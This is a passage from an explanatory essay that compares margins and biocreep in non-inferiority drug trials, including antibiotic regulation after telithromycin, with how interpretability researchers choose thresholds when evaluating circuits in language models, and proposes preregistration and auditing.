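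Practice may be improving. *Non-Inferiority Trials*, a systematic review, found that about half of trials justified the margin, mostly by clinical judgement, compared with 30–45% in earlier reviews. But *Methodological standards in non-inferiority AIDS trials* found a justification in only 4 of 18 trials, although all 18 had fixed a margin in advance. Fixing a margin in advance prevents investigators from fitting it to the results, but it doesn't justify the margin they chose.

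Investigators who have no specific reason for a margin may fall back on a customary one. One of the telemedicine studies justified its margin by saying that 10% is typical in medical trials. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation* (Gladstone and Vach, 2014) collected 174 trials and found that the median margin for yes-or-no outcomes such as cure was also 10 percentage points. The established treatment in those trials succeeded in 82% of patients on average, so a loss of 10 points would raise the failure rate from 18% to 28%, an increase of more than half.

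### Biocreep

A small loss of effectiveness may be acceptable once, but the next company may compare its drug with the slightly worse one that passed. Over several generations, the drugs that pass could drift towards being no better than placebo. Critics call this drift biocreep.

In an invented example, 65% of patients recover from an infection without treatment, and Drug A raises this to 80%. Each later drug is 5 percentage points worse than the one before, and each trial has 500 patients per group and a margin of 10 points.

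| Drug | True recovery rate | Chance of passing against the previous drug | Chance of passing against drug A |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 75% | 47% | 47% |
| C | 70% | 43% | 2.5% |
| D | 65% | 39% | about 0.01% |

Drug D does nothing, yet it has a 39% chance of passing against drug C. The 10-point margin is smaller than drug A's 15-point effect but twice drug C's 5-point effect. Without a placebo group, nobody running the last trial would see that the margin is larger than drug C's effect.

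The chance that all three drugs pass is 8%, but if companies test many candidates at each stage, one will eventually pass. Requiring each drug to preserve half of its comparator's effect would slow the decline. If the requirement worked perfectly, drug B would keep at least 7.5 points, drug C 3.75 and drug D about 1.9.

Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010), in *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, simulated this process. Each run began with a placebo-controlled trial of an effective drug, followed by ten non-inferiority trials in which a new drug had to preserve half of the comparator's effect. They repeated each scenario 1,000 times. Biocreep was rare as long as a drug's effect stayed the same from trial to trial. In the scenario they describe in most detail, an ineffective drug won approval in 0.6% of runs and a harmful one in none. The standard treatment's effect tended to fluctuate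 rather than fall steadily.

The results were worse when the constancy assumption failed. In one set of scenarios, the share of patients who could benefit from any of the drugs fell from 95% in the first trial to 45% in the last. Ineffective drugs then won approval in up to 16.3% of runs and harmful ones in up to 4.9%. Larger trials helped less. If the analysts also ignored the uncertainty in the comparator's estimated effect, the rates rose to 48% for ineffective drugs and 36% for harmful ones. Later drugs also passed more easily when the first trial, by chance, overestimated the original drug's effect.

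Poor adherence has a similar effect. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if 10% of patients switch to the other group's treatment, the chance of wrongly declaring non-inferiority can rise from 2.5% to 8–10%.

Evidence from actual trials is more reassuring but indirect. GAO found no evidence of biocreep among the 18 approvals, and FDA officials said later trials would most likely keep using the original comparator unless the newer drug had proved superior. But GAO noted that trials without a placebo group can't show how close a drug's effect is to that of placebo, so its finding can't rule out biocreep.

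In *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?*, Beryl and Vach (2011) obtained the results of 63 registered trials. They found, unexpectedly, that the new treatments did better on average than the old ones, and concluded that biocreep was "not imminent, at least on average".

In 2014, Gladstone and Vach examined how well the margins would protect patients if new treatments were usually a little worse than the old ones. If 69% of them were worse, a treatment that passed the median trial still had a 56% chance of being worse than the old one. "Worse" here includes differences too small to matter. Typical margins therefore filter out few inferior treatments, so the good average in the 63 trials probably came more from the quality of the drugs tested than from the margins.

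The simplest protection is to keep comparing new drugs with the same well-established one. *Efficient Delivery of Investigational Antibacterial Agents via Sustainable Clinical Trial Networks* recommends this for antibiotics. *A victim of its own progress*, which is about drugs that prevent migraine, proposes basing margins at least partly on placebo-controlled trials of the comparator.

### Antibiotics after telithromycin

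Antibiotics have been at the centre of this dispute because so many of them reached the market through non-inferiority trials. In 1992 the FDA was already advising makers of anti-infective drugs to consult it about comparators to avoid biocreep. Attention grew with telithromycin, which Sanofi-Aventis sold as Ketek.

In April 2001, FDA's advisers recommended that the agency not approve Ketek until the company had shown in a large trial that the drug was safe, according to BioCentury's *Political science* (2006). FDA approved it in 2004. *Ketek* (2008), by the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, accuses FDA officials of hiding evidence of fraud in a clinical trial and of continuing to cite the fraudulent study after dozens of patients had fallen ill or died from liver problems.

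The fraud had nothing to do with margins, but the liver problems made the size of the drug's benefit important. Two of its approved uses were sinusitis and bronchitis, which often clear up without treatment. Like drug D in the example, an antibiotic that does nothing for such an illness can perform nearly as well as an established one. The non-inferiority trials therefore left doctors unsure whether the benefit outweighed even a rare risk. Pharma Intelligence's *Antibiotic Efficacy Rereview Would Be Triggered Only By Safety Issues* reports that FDA's advisers recommended withdrawing both uses but supported continued sale for pneumonia.

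By then, members of Congress from both parties had asked GAO to investigate FDA's use of non-inferiority trials, according to FDAnews' *Ketek Prompts Lawmakers to Question FDA Clinical Trial Protocols*. FDA became more cautious about new antibiotics. It asked for further trials of Replidyne's antibiotic Orapem and said it would like a comparison with placebo or proof of superiority. BioWorld reported that this would delay the drug by at least two years, and that every antibiotic then on the market had relied on non-inferiority trials. FDA did not plan to demand new trials of those older drugs unless safety concerns arose.

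GAO found that by 2010 FDA had limited the illnesses for which it accepted such trials and had reviewed the trials more rigorously. Among the antibacterial drugs in GAO's sample, the margins were 10% for Cubicin, Tygacil and Vibativ, and 10% and 15% for Doribax. Even a 10% margin could be hard to meet. The consumer group Public Citizen noted that one of two trials comparing the antibiotic cethromycin with an older drug had failed to rule out a 10% loss.

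*Markey and Grassley as Brutus* (2010), a post on a blog about antibiotics, called the change a "nosedive into gagaland" and blamed the influence of statisticians. A stricter margin can delay or block useful drugs as well as useless ones. Non-inferiority trials still remained common. Craven (2022), in *Study*, a news report on research in *BMJ Medicine*, says that they supported about half of the new antibiotics the research covered.

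### Whom the trials serve

There is also an ethical objection to these trials. Volunteers accept unknown risks, and if the trial succeeds, the company gets a product to sell, while future patients may get a drug slightly worse than the one already available. Some of the experts GAO interviewed wanted FDA to say more firmly that companies should use non-inferiority trials only as a last resort.

FDA's main reply is that the alternative can be worse. According to *When can Non-Inferiority Trials Establish Efficacy?* (Brennan, 2016), FDA's final guidance gives the ethics of withholding an effective treatment as the usual reason for choosing a non-inferiority design. Regulators also point to benefits other than efficacy. Exjade, for example, was a once-daily tablet, while the only other treatment for its patients was an infusion lasting 8 to 24 hours a day.

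This explains why a trial may have no placebo group, but not why FDA should approve a drug without requiring the company to show that it is better than the old one in some respect. The objection is therefore strongest against devices such as the stents with wide margins and no clear advantage. It is much weaker against a drug like Exjade, where patients gain something they can weigh against a small loss.

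### When one researcher makes every choice

Circuit researchers are tempted to pick a threshold that gives a small, readable circuit, whereas the temptation in clinical trials is to save money by enrolling fewer patients. In Elimadi's experiment with two copies of GPT-2 small, raising the requirement from 86% to 92% increased one circuit from 1,000 edges to 16,000. A researcher who saw those results before choosing a threshold would have a strong reason to decide that 85% was enough.

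Circuit papers rarely report when the threshold was chosen, so readers can't tell whether it was set after the results were known. In model compression, a related field, Singh found that none of 16 announcements stated an acceptable loss in advance.

McCann (2026) tried to prevent this in *Polymorphism Is Rotation* by setting numerical thresholds before the analysis. McCann trained a 104,448-parameter transformer to read sequences of brackets and report properties such as how deeply they were nested. The explanation had to meet four requirements.

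| What McCann compared | Bar | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model's predictions and the answers of an exact algorithm (KL divergence) | below 0.0001 | missed, at 1.74 times the limit |
| The weights of the explanation and the model (mean squared error) | below 0.001 | passed by construction |
| Predicted and measured effects of altering one component (correlation) | above 0.99 | passed by construction |
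| Predicted and measured losses after ablating one component (correlation) | above 0.99 | passed by construction |

The bars were useful because McCann had to report the first result as a miss and couldn't describe it as "close to the algorithm". But McCann acknowledges that the three passes are not evidence for the explanation.

The original plan was to predict the effect of altering a component from its gradient, a method called attribution patching. Across five training runs, the correlation between prediction and measurement ranged from −0.63 to 0.59. McCann replaced this method with integrated gradients, which adds up the gradient along a path between the component's average activation and its actual one. That sum is mathematically equal to the effect of mean ablation, which the experiment measured, so the correlation had to be almost perfect regardless of the explanation.

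McCann also changed the explanation. The plan was to compile a separate program for comparison, but McCann instead built the specification from the trained model's own weights, so the difference in weights was zero. McCann describes a change to the training penalty as the project's only deviation from its plan, but also reports these two changes.

The informative test was applying the explanation to other copies of the network, trained from different starting points. On those copies, the correlations were only 0.52 to 0.69, and the error in the weights was about 0.5, or 500 times the limit. McCann traced the failure to a rotation between the networks' internal coordinates, and says the fixed thresholds made the failure too clear to explain away.

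The project shows that fixing a number in advance is not enough, because a researcher can keep the same threshold and still turn a failure into a pass by changing the measurement. The EMA asks companies to specify both the margin and the method for calculating the confidence interval beforehand. A circuit researcher would likewise have to fix the metric, the type of ablation and the prompts.

McCann also justifies some thresholds better than others. The limit on the model's predictions is based on the level at which a larger test would reveal no new disagreements, but the paper gives no comparable reason for choosing a correlation of 0.99 over 0.95.

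### An audit checklist

Another proposal is to have other people check the work. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) calls for shared guidelines and a public platform where researchers can post replications, criticisms and negative results at any time. It cites two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory explanations of the same behaviour. A third paper later found that both explanations were partly right but could not be compared directly because the papers used different methods.

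Their first checklist includes these checks:

| Problem | Check |
|---|---|
| A plausible explanation that fails on other data | Test it on altered inputs and on data held back |
| Results from favourable examples only | Use random or complete data, and report failures |
| No comparison with a null case | Run the method on random models or scrambled labels |
| Correlations with no causal test | Ablate components or intervene in another way |

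These checks would catch several of the failures described earlier, such as Gao and Gao's first choice of replacement values, under which no circuit could have done well. None of the checks sets a margin. Lan and colleagues want minimal requirements and warn against turning arbitrary preferences into rules. They also warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour.

An auditor could still ask when the authors chose their threshold, what they had already seen and why a larger gap would matter. But evidence from medicine suggests that asking may not be enough. CONSORT, a widely used reporting guideline for medical trials, recommends basing the margin on clinical judgement, yet only about half of trials justify theirs.

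### Biocreep in explanations

Explanations can drift as drugs can if each one simplifies the last. Suppose a researcher replaces part of a model with an autoencoder, finds a circuit in the replacement, and then prunes that circuit so that people can label it. Each version keeps 85% of the previous version's logit difference. If the full model's logit difference is 3.56, as GPT-2 small's is on IOI, and the baseline is zero, the three versions score 3.03, 2.57 and 2.19. Each passes an 85% threshold against its predecessor, but the last keeps only 61% of the full model's logit difference.

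Shares multiply in this way, whereas margins in fixed units add. If each of the three steps may shift the score by up to 0.36, the total shift may reach 1.08. To keep the total within 0.36, the researcher could allow only 0.12 per step. An average score can also hide the drift if a later version overshoots.

Benchmarks pose a more realistic danger. When researchers score a new search method by whether it recovers the manual IOI circuit, the circuit replaces the model as the standard of comparison, just as drug C replaced drug A. Zhang and colleagues found that the circuit reproduced only 15% of the model's errors under mean ablation. A method that matched the circuit perfectly would have the same defect, and a method that found the missing heads would lose points for including them.

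Lan and colleagues propose recording which assumptions, experiments and earlier claims each new claim depends on. With such a record, researchers who found a fault in the IOI circuit could identify which later results relied on the circuit. Nobody appears to have measured how far a real chain of explanations has drifted.

The remedy is easier to apply here than in medicine, because researchers can usually run the last explanation directly against the full model, which doesn't change over the years as patients and medical care do. Ameisen and colleagues already test explanations found in a replacement model by intervening on the original. A chain of explanations is harder to check when it ends in a verbal description that nobody can run, or when outsiders have no access to the full model.

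### No regulator, no patients and cheap repetition

Circuit researchers have no equivalent of the FDA to object to a margin before the experiment, and reviewers of a circuit paper usually see the threshold and the result together. In GAO's sample, the FDA found poorly designed non-inferiority trials in nine applications, and it had told all of those companies about its concerns an average of 30 months before they applied.

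Testing against an ablated baseline also harms no patients, so circuit researchers have no ethical reason to rely on a chain of indirect comparisons. But without patients, it is harder to say what harm a wide margin does. It gives the researcher a simpler circuit to publish, while the harm falls on those who use the circuit later.

The greatest difference is that interpretability experiments cost far less to repeat than drug trials. FDA did not revisit the older antibiotics after telithromycin, but several groups have retested the IOI circuit since 2022 with other ablations, metrics and prompts. A researcher who chose a threshold after seeing the data can also test the circuit again on new prompts.

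Because interpretability tests are easy to repeat, researchers can also search more easily for a favourable result. Suppose a bad circuit has a 5% chance of passing under any one combination of metric and ablation. If the results were independent, a researcher who tried 20 combinations would have a 64% chance of finding at least one that the circuit passes. Results on the same circuit are related, so the true figure would be lower, but there were 15,840 combinations to choose from in Mahale's preregistered study. A drug company could never afford that many trials, and if it ran even 20, regulators would want to see all of them.
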